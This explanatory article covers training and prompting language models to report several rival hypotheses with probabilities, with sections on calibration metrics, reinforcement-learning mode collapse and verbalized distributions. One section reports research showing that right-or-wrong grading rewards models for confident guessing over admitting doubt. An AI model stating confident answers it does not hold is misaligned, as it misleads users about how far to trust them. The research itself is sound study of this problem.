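# Training AI models to hold and report several competing hypotheses

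## What it means to hold and report several hypotheses

Most language models write one answer per question. Some researchers train them to write several rival answers instead, each with a probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who was coughing up blood, had a fever and was underweight. A model trained to give several diagnoses assigned a probability of 0.40 to tuberculosis and 0.30 each to pneumonia and bronchitis. For a similar patient, a model that the same team had trained to give a single diagnosis answered tuberculosis. A doctor who read only that final answer would not have learned that pneumonia was also a possibility.

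The three diagnoses form a hypothesis set, which is a list of distinct rival answers to one question. One, several or none of them may be right. Ordering them by plausibility gives a ranking. The probabilities are usually more informative than the ranking, and sometimes the two disagree. In its chain of thought (the reasoning it wrote before its answer), the model placed pneumonia second and bronchitis third and described bronchitis as the less likely of the two, but it then gave both a probability of 0.30.

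Researchers call a probability that a model writes out like this a verbalized confidence, as opposed to one computed from the model's internals. A list whose written probabilities sum to one is a verbalized distribution. The patient's three numbers sum to one, so if exactly one diagnosis can be right, they leave no probability for a lung tumour or any other condition off the list. A remainder option, meaning an entry for "none of the above", would let the model assign some probability to those conditions.

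### The practice before language models

Physicians have long worked from a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, which they shorten by asking questions and ordering tests. The best-known defence of this habit in science is *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, an 1889 lecture by the geologist T. C. Chamberlin that *Science* published in 1890. Chamberlin thought that investigators with only one explanation grow attached to it and start to notice mainly the facts that suit it, so he recommended working with several hypotheses at once. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer turned a similar idea into a procedure in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of material written for the agency between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down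 the side, then looks for evidence against each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them is little help. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is ill but hardly narrows down the illness. The seventh of the eight steps is to report how likely every hypothesis is, because calling one hypothesis "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%. Experimenters have since tested the procedure on people.

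### How a language model arrives at one answer

Given a question, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, normally with some randomness, then adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs. This means the model has a probability distribution over whole answers, but the user sees only one sample from it.

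After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning. The model answers practice questions, a grader scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. A common scheme gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose that only one of the patient's three diagnoses is right, and that the true chances are 0.40 for tuberculosis and 0.30 for each of the others. A model that always answers tuberculosis scores 0.40 on average, while one that varies its answers in those proportions scores 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34, so the training favours always giving the most likely diagnosis. Puri and colleagues got their model to give three diagnoses by changing what the grader rewards.

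### One unknown answer or several right ones

Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The doctor suspects appendicitis or a kidney stone, and might order a blood count and a urinalysis to find out which. Both tests are appropriate, so the doctor knows at least two right answers to "which test would be suitable?" but does not yet know the one right answer to "what does this patient have?"

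The diagnoses compete, so their probabilities can sum to at most one, and raising the probability of appendicitis means lowering that of the kidney stone or some unlisted illness. Each of the tests could have a probability of 0.95, because they do not compete.

This matters for the patient at the start, because the medical dataset behind that example accepts several diagnoses per patient. For another patient in the dataset who had a fever and was coughing up blood, the accepted list had nine entries, from pneumonia and tuberculosis to angina and acid reflux. The training therefore rewards a number that matches the chance that tuberculosis is *on the accepted list*. A doctor would more naturally read 0.40 as the chance that the patient has tuberculosis, and the printed answer doesn't show which meaning is correct.

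Several hypotheses can also be correct together, as parts of one explanation. Chamberlin's example was the origin of the Great Lakes basins. Some geologists thought the basins were old river valleys whose outlets had been blocked, others that glaciers had dug them out, and others that the earth's crust had sunk. Chamberlin thought all three causes had contributed and that the problem was to find out how much. If a geologist wrote 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 beside those causes, the numbers would be each cause's share of the total effect, and it would be a mistake to score them as probabilities.

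### An uncertain fact or an ambiguous question

A model may also give varying answers because the question is unclear. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) mentions the question "What book should I read next?" A model could know everything about every book in print and still have good reason to offer several, because the question doesn't say who is asking or what they enjoy. The case of the appendicitis patient is different because the question is clear but a fact is missing.

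Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation inherent in the question or the data. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) classes both ambiguous wording and questions with several equally correct phrasings of the answer as aleatoric. The two are worth keeping apart here because a question can have several right answers without being ambiguous. For example, one of the models in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* was given a clear request for a program that checks whether two numbers have the same number of digits. It wrote two correct versions, one that compares the numbers' lengths as text and another that repeatedly divides by ten and counts.

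A model that lacks a fact needs more evidence, while a model given an unclear question should ask the user what they meant. The two cases can look alike from outside because both produce a spread of answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reviews work showing that the common measures of uncertainty pick up both, which makes them worse at predicting errors when questions are ambiguous. It cites a 2025 proof that measures based on agreement between repeated answers, or between several models, are guaranteed to track lack of knowledge only when there is no ambiguity. On ambiguous question sets, the performance of these measures fell to near chance. In the paper's own experiments, information about ambiguity helped predict errors even on question sets that were not ambiguous. A wide spread of answers is therefore weak evidence on its own that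 the model does not know the answer.

### Holding alternatives and reporting them

Chamberlin suspected that his own method made its practitioners rather taciturn, because someone who has learned to follow several lines of thought in parallel can still put only one of them into words at a time. Language models have a similar problem. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, illustrate it with the question "What is the main city of France?" In their example, the model's internal distribution is mostly Paris, with some weight on Toulouse and Marseille, but the ordinary reply names only Paris. A faithful report would mention all three cities, make clear that Paris is by far the most likely, and add nothing that the distribution does not contain, such as a remark that Orléans was once the capital.

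Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether a model's report matches the distribution of its own answers. They took a fresh answer from the model, hid one word, and had a second model guess that word, once given the report and once given 50 sampled answers. If the report carries the same information as the samples, the two guesses should agree. Even recent reasoning models did poorly when asked to describe their own distribution. Reports were faithful when the researchers first sampled many answers and then had a model summarize them.

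In that experiment, a model holds an alternative if it has some chance of writing it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead treat a belief as a single hidden number between 0 and 1 that should explain how a model responds to many differently worded requests about the same case. They posed 16 requests about each of 1,500 cases, 500 each from screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred the hidden number from one kind of response and used it to predict the other. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, and the models' stated probabilities were good measures of the hidden number. Weaker models did much worse.

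*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes experiments with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on a model that was forecasting events recovered a confidence signal that matched outcomes better than the probability the model wrote down. This suggests that overconfidence is mostly a fault in how models report their confidence.

The two results can both be true because the studies compared stated probabilities with different things. Smolin and Wilder checked them against the model's other responses, while the forecasting study checked them against what happened. A model that states 0.9 wherever 0.7 would be right, and 0.8 wherever 0.6 would be, still ranks its cases correctly and may bet accordingly. An observer could then predict its choices very well from numbers that are all too high. Smolin and Wilder also used only yes-or-no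 questions, so their result gives some support to the claim that a capable model holds a degree of belief in one proposition. Testing whether it also holds a stable set of five rival explanations would require extending their method.

### Scoring the stated probabilities

Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence from uncertainty, two terms that people often mix up. Confidence is the probability a model gives to a particular answer, such as 0.40 for tuberculosis, while uncertainty is how spread out the probability is over all the possible answers. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It is still wrong on the other 30%, but its confidence tells users how much to rely on each answer.

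Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts answers into groups of similar confidence (Puri and colleagues use ten), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and zero. The first group holds 60% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

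ECE doesn't measure how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right and it gives every one a probability of 0.5, its ECE is zero, but a reader can't tell which answers to trust. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. An answer given a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8² = 0.64 if it is wrong and 0.2² = 0.04 if it is right. The model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25. A model that states 0.9 on half its answers and 0.1 on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates, also has an ECE of zero but scores 0.09.

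The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Let *p* be the believed probability that the answer is right and *q* the stated one. The expected cost is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero exactly when *q* = *p*. Without the squaring, the forecaster could do better by exaggerating. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties for the same two reports are 0.21 and 0.30. A proper rule does not ensure that the belief itself is a good one.

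Puri and colleagues score a hypothesis set by averaging the Brier score over its entries, so the result depends on how many answers are right. If tuberculosis is the only right answer for the patient at the start, the report of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 gets a penalty of (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.18. If all three diagnoses are on the accepted list, the same report gets a penalty of about 0.45, and the model should have given each diagnosis a probability close to 1.

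A reward based only on whether the final answer is correct does not depend on the probability the model states. A right answer receives the same reward whether the model gives it 0.40 or 1.00, and a wrong answer receives no extra penalty when the model was certain.

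## How training for a single answer suppresses the alternatives

Always answering tuberculosis earns only slightly more on average than varying the answer (0.40 versus 0.34), but the reward favors shifting all the way to it. If the model names tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis with probabilities *x*, *y* and *z*, its average reward is 0.40*x* + 0.30*y* + 0.30*z*. Moving one percentage point from pneumonia to tuberculosis adds 0.001, whether the model currently says tuberculosis 40% of the time or 98%. The average reward is therefore highest when the model always answers tuberculosis (*x* = 1), even though 60% of such patients have something else.

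Training approaches that point gradually. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the speed for an idealized model that picks directly among whole answers. Let *p* be an answer's probability and *a* its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the model's current average. Then

rate of change of log(*p*₁/*p*₂) = *p*₁*a*₁ − *p*₂*a*₂.

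If the model starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the reward for tuberculosis is 0.06 above the average of 0.34 and the reward for pneumonia is 0.04 below it. The rate is 0.40 × 0.06 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.036, and it stays positive as long as the other diagnoses have any probability.

The same formula predicts that training will favour one answer over others that are equally correct. Suppose a model writes one correct program 30% of the time, a different correct program 20% of the time, and faulty code otherwise. Both correct programs earn 1, which is 0.5 above the average, but the model writes the first more often, so training reinforces it more. The odds in its favour grow at a rate of 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.05. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. When they trained a model with a standard algorithm on a grid with four equally good targets, the model put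 most of its probability on one target. In the programming example, though, the drift is proportional to the model's error rate, so it slows as the model improves, and real training may end before the odds have shifted much.

### What a penalty for leaving the starting model preserves

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the trained model close to the one they started with. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. Training then maximizes the average reward minus *β* times the divergence, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *P*₀(*y*) is the starting probability of answer *y* and *R*(*y*) its reward, the best possible model gives it the probability

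*P*(*y*) = *P*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each answer. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes *Z*:

*P*(*y*₁)/*P*(*y*₂) = *P*₀(*y*₁)/*P*₀(*y*₂) × e^((*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₂))/*β*).

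GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, so their relative odds don't change. The two correct programs would go from 30% and 20% to 60% and 40%. An answer that starts out rare relative to other correct answers stays rare relative to them, whatever the strength of the penalty.

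Rival diagnoses earn different rewards on average. The reward for any one patient is 1 or 0, but across patients who look alike it averages 0.40 for tuberculosis and 0.30 for pneumonia. If the starting model also assigns the diagnoses probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the best model assigns tuberculosis 0.42 when the penalty's weight *β* is 1, 0.64 when it is 0.1 and 0.9999 when it is 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting, and there a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. So the penalty can preserve several right answers that earn the same reward, but at its usual strength it does almost nothing to preserve competing hypotheses.

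In practice, training can still suppress some of several equally right answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as *β* shrinks, the formula approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its right ones in their original proportions. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and always writing the same right answer is much easier to learn. Dymetman's toy model wrote sequences of three symbols but could see only the previous symbol. A sequence counted as right if its first and last symbols matched, which made nine sequences right. With 1/*β* = 5, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and with 1/*β* = 10, it put 97% on a single right sequence.

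### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a separate argument about whether a model should answer at all. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way and gave no credit for admitting doubt. Developers compare and select models by such scores, which favors models that guess even if nobody uses a benchmark as a training reward.

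"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model that a correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected score for giving it is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.40 should decline to answer.

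*Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), with more evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The ranking reversed when the questions stated how the grader would score errors and abstentions. The researchers also had four 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This method reduced errors in all four models but lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

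This explains why a model with weak evidence answers "tuberculosis" instead of "I don't know", but not why it leaves out pneumonia and bronchitis, since "I don't know" would leave them out too. A model can learn to abstain at exactly the right times and still never name a second hypothesis.

### Better first answers, fewer questions within reach

Researchers usually test for narrowing with pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. When a model's most common answer is wrong, pass@k at a large *k* shows whether the model still sometimes gives the right one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was LLaMA-3.1-8B.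 The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose the model answers each of two questions correctly 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and with 64 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its accuracy to 90% on one question and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 drops to 50%.

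With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. With a KL penalty of *β* = 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without it and pass@128 was much lower.

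Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, examined which questions each model gained or lost the ability to answer. They sampled between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question for most models, and 256 for OLMo-2.

| Trained model | Questions tested | Solved only after training | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 3,404 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
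| Nemotron-1-7B | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 1,547 | 83 | 104 |

Luck affects these counts, because a model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it is unlikely to explain ProRL's 163 losses against 36 gains. It could easily explain Phi-4's 23 losses against 16 gains. Despite these losses, every model in the table except OLMo-2 still solved at least 93% of the questions its starting model had solved.

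Reinforcement learning, rather than further training in general, seems to suppress the alternatives. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics data, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate worked solutions. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved more questions on the first attempt (40.8% against 36.0%). With 256 attempts per question, the model trained by imitation solved 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55.2%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model widened the range of questions a model could solve.

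But training models to imitate example answers can also reduce variety. Hu and colleagues review work in which models produced fewer distinct outputs after each stage of training, including the imitation stage. In later stages, human raters' preference for typical text reduces variety further.

### The dispute over narrowing

*ProRL* (2025) argues that the crossover appears mainly in areas where the starting model was already well trained, and that longer reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with *ProRL*, gives this view some support. On three kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested, but it fell behind on others. In a leg-counting task, it solved 28% of the questions with one attempt, compared with the starting model's 4%. With 1,024 attempts,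 it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

The question was still disputed in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replied to Yue and colleagues that training on a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, and they found a slight improvement in pass@k when the model made 32 attempts per training question instead of eight. Their models and those of Wu and colleagues are small by the standards of late 2026, so neither study is a good guide to the limits of the largest current systems.

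Much of this dispute is about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems, but a model that learns to do so could still give a narrower range of answers to each one. Wu and colleagues measured that range as the entropy of 32 final answers to the same question, which is zero when all 32 agree and rises as they spread out. Entropy fell in every comparison they made. For ProRL, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% while entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Part of that fall is welcome, because entropy also drops when a model stops giving wrong answers to questions it can solve. These were mathematics problems with one checkable answer, but when a patient's symptoms fit three diseases, the same narrowing would remove information that a doctor needs.

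### Gone, or only unlikely to appear

Every possible token keeps some probability after training, so the model could still write any alternative answer unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. But an answer's probability can become too small to matter. If an answer has probability *s*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts to appear with 95% confidence, and one with a probability of one in a million takes about three million. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt is probably below about 1 in 2,700, and the "lost" questions in these studies can show no more than that.

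Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, recovers some of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's output was as varied as the starting model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. More randomness in word choice does not necessarily mean more varied conclusions. ProRL's word-by-word choices became more uncertain during training, even as its final answers converged.

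Asking a model for several answers in one reply may work better than sampling it repeatedly. When Puri and colleagues sampled a model three times after training it to give one diagnosis, it often repeated itself, scoring 0.62 out of 1 for distinct answers. When they asked it for three diagnoses at once, that score rose to 0.99, and its score for correct diagnoses rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.67. So training had not erased the model's ability to give other diagnoses. A model trained to give one diagnosis with a stated confidence also produced three distinct diagnoses on request, but its score for correct ones fell from 0.65 to 0.49.

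## Asking a model to state several answers with probabilities

A user can ask a model for several answers with probabilities, but the wording of the request affects how much the user can trust the probabilities it gives. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared three wordings in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. The first asks for a single answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The second, verbalized top-*k*, asks for the *k* best guesses with a confidence for each, and the researchers mostly set *k* to 2. The third, which they proposed, asks for a verbalized distribution, in which the model lists the possible answers and makes their probabilities sum to one.

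They illustrate the difference with a multiple-choice question about what advertising regulators forbid, which had nine options.

| Request | Reply |
|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | 0.98 for I |
| Two best guesses | 0.95 for I and 0.35 for H |
| A full distribution | 0.60 for I, 0.15 for E, 0.10 for H, 0.05 for B and 0.02 for each of the other five |

The two guesses add up to 1.30, although only one option can be right. In the distribution, the model first gave the five least likely options 0, so the total was only 0.90. It then tried 0.05 for each of them, which brought the total to 1.15, and finally settled on 0.02 each, for a total of 1.00. Option I was at 0.60 from the start, so its lower probability didn't come from adjusting the numbers to add up to 1. If option I is correct, the reply of 0.98 gets the best Brier score of the three, but it takes many questions to find out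 which wording works best.

An open question doesn't list possible answers, so the model may not think of the right one. The prompt therefore asks for fewer than five candidates and always includes a remainder option. For the patient who was coughing up blood, the model might answer tuberculosis 0.35, pneumonia 0.25, bronchitis 0.20 and "none of the above" 0.20. Part of the last 0.20 now covers the lung tumour that the earlier list excluded.

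### How the three wordings compare

Wang and colleagues used three multiple-choice sets: MedQA (1,273 medical questions), the much harder MedXpertQA (2,450) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions on subjects from law to physics). They also used two open-ended sets: 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and 644 clinical cases from MedCaseReasoning, limited to those GPT-5 could solve. For the commercial models and DeepSeek-V3, they sampled up to 1,000 questions per set to save money. They counted the model's highest-probability answer as its final answer and had another language model judge whether the open-ended answers were right.

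The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the sets of each kind.

| Model | Multiple choice: one answer | Top 2 | Distribution | Open: one answer | Top 2 | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
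| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

Accuracy barely changed. GPT-4.1 got 67.2% of the open questions right when it gave one answer and 66.9% when it gave a distribution. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4.1's AUROC on multiple choice rose from 0.648 to 0.760. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gained less. Its average ECE fell from 0.154 with one answer to 0.104 with a distribution.

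Asking for a distribution improved calibration on average but worsened it for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 on MedQA. GPT-4.1, which was right 94% of the time there, had an ECE of 0.053 with one answer and 0.073 with a distribution. DeepSeek-V3's ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.096. When a model is nearly always right, making it name alternatives probably takes probability away from correct answers. On MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 was right about 40% of the time, its ECE fell from 0.564 to 0.290. That is a large improvement, but a doctor still couldn't take the resulting probabilities at face value.

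Earlier evidence on top-*k* lists is mixed too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews a 2023 study in which GPT-4 was better calibrated on two question sets when it gave four candidates instead of one, but worse calibrated on a third. It also reviews other work in which the candidates' confidences often added up to more than 1.

### What the remainder and the sum-to-one rule contribute

Wang and colleagues tested the prompt with each part removed in turn. Removing the remainder option raised ECE on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B, but only from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1. Qwen3-4B more often fails to list the right answer, and without a remainder option it must then divide all its probability among wrong answers.

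Removing the requirement that probabilities sum to one raised GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.136 to 0.223 on multiple choice and from 0.100 to 0.175 on open questions. The researchers then divided each probability given without the requirement by the total, so 0.95 and 0.35 would become 0.73 and 0.27. On multiple choice, this gave a lower ECE than having the model make the probabilities sum to one itself (0.109 against 0.136 for GPT-4.1, and 0.145 against 0.202 for Qwen3-4B).

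That advantage came entirely from MedXpertQA, where division cut GPT-4.1's error from 0.290 to 0.115. On MMLU-Pro, division raised the error from 0.045 to 0.129. Models are usually overconfident on hard questions, so almost anything that lowers their stated confidence will improve calibration there. This probably explains some of the benefit of asking for a distribution.

However, division lowers confidence more for an answer with a strong rival than for one without, so the result carries some information about the alternatives. On multiple choice, dividing raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750, nearly the 0.760 it reached when the model balanced the numbers itself, but on open questions it lowered the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) applies a related correction. The model writes five rival answers, and the method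 uses the model's confidence in them to scale down its confidence in the original. Combined with agreement among five repeated answers, this gave GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.089 on SimpleQA.

### Whether the rest of the list is any good

Nearly all of these figures describe only the top answer. Someone who asks for alternatives also needs the other probabilities to be right. Wang and colleagues tested this for Qwen3-4B on the multiple-choice sets by adding up the squared errors over all the options, for a score between 0 (perfect) and 2. The model scored 0.387 on MedQA, 0.452 on MMLU-Pro and 1.190 on MedXpertQA.

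The last score is very poor. If a question has *n* options and a model gives each one a probability of 1/*n*, its score is

(1 − 1/*n*)² + (*n* − 1)/*n*² = 1 − 1/*n*,

which is below 1 however many options there are. On the hardest set, then, the model's distributions were less accurate than an even spread, which requires no medical knowledge at all. This was a small model, and GPT-4.1 might have done much better, but the good ECE figures for larger models don't settle the matter because they leave the rivals out.

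The open sets give some indirect evidence. On HotpotQA, both Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 tended to list more candidates and put more probability on the remainder when they were less sure of their first answer, as one would hope. But the pattern was inconsistent, and the remainder's share dropped sharply when confidence was between 0.3 and 0.4. GPT-4.1 listed fewer candidates than Qwen3-4B but included the right answer more often.

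### What remains after training

On open questions, Qwen3-4B was still best calibrated when asked for a distribution, even after it had been trained to state its confidence. Wang and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning with each of the three prompts. The reward combined correctness with a Brier penalty on the top answer, and a distribution that did not sum to one scored −1. Averaged over the open questions, Qwen3-4B's ECE after training was 0.254 with one answer, 0.153 with two guesses and 0.093 with a distribution.

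Most of that difference came from questions unlike those in training. The model was trained on HotpotQA, and on new HotpotQA questions the three prompts gave 0.054, 0.045 and 0.029. On the clinical cases, which it was not trained on, they gave 0.454, 0.260 and 0.156. So a model can learn to state a good single confidence on a familiar kind of question, but that skill transferred badly to the unfamiliar cases. Listing rival answers seems to have helped it transfer.

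Training also improved the score for the full list on MedXpertQA, but only from 1.190 to 1.124. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B-Base solved fewer of the clinical cases with the distribution (24.5%) than after ordinary training for correctness alone (27.6%). It often gave several candidates the same probability, which left no clear first choice.

### Why listing rivals can harm mathematics

Asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution made it less accurate on OlympiadBench problems. Its accuracy was 0.734 when it gave one answer with a confidence, 0.684 with two guesses and 0.670 with a distribution. Its expected calibration error also rose, from 0.239 to 0.305.

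Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way models solve such problems. Each step of a derivation is usually either right or wrong, so a model arrives at one result with no natural runner-up. A model can find a second diagnosis by asking what else would explain the symptoms, but to give a second value for an integral it would have to solve the problem again by another route or invent a wrong number. An invented number doesn't help the reader judge whether the first one is right. If the derivation contains a mistake, the true answer is probably not on the list, so most of the doubt belongs in the remainder, the probability not given to any listed answer.

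The results on MMLU-Pro support this explanation, because its mathematics questions list the alternative answers. On these questions, the Brier score was slightly better when the model gave a distribution (0.066) than when it gave one answer (0.072). The model could weigh alternatives well enough when the question supplied them, so it seems to have trouble coming up with them.

Reinforcement learning on 2,359 problems from another mathematics set, MATH, raised accuracy when the model gave a distribution from 0.670 to 0.740 and lowered ECE to 0.205. The loss of accuracy was not permanent, but a user who only changes the prompt on an existing model would still see it.

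A larger model has the same problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 problems from four mathematics contests. It solved 57.5% on average when it only had to reason and answer, 51.5% when it also had to state its confidence, 49.1% when it had to give a distribution, and 44.9% when it had to give top-*k* guesses. Stating confidence in a single answer was thus enough to cause more than half of the loss seen with a distribution. The model was badly overconfident in all three formats. Estimating confidence afterwards avoids the loss, because the model has already finished its answer. Li and colleagues did this by counting the words in the solution on which two other models strongly disagreed, and got an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.5% on the same contests.

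### Verbalized sampling and what its numbers mean

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also asks for several answers with probabilities, but its aim is variety. Most of its experiments use tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing jokes and stories. The prompt tells the model to write five responses, each with a numeric probability, as if sampling at random from everything it might say. A variant asks for responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10.

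They trace the lack of variety partly to the people whose ratings developers use in training. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward for an answer *y* becomes

*R*(*y*) = *R*₀(*y*) + *α* log *P*₀(*y*),

where *R*₀ is the answer's real quality, *P*₀ is its probability under the starting model, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is, and *α* is the strength of the preference. To estimate *α*, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of human ratings. Both responses in each pair answered the same request and had the same rating for correctness. Raters still found the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated *α* of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which starting model measured typicality.

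This changes the earlier result about the KL penalty, under which two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Putting the new reward into the same formula gives, for two answers of equal quality,

*P*(*y*₁)/*P*(*y*₂) = (*P*₀(*y*₁)/*P*₀(*y*₂))^(1 + *α*/*β*).

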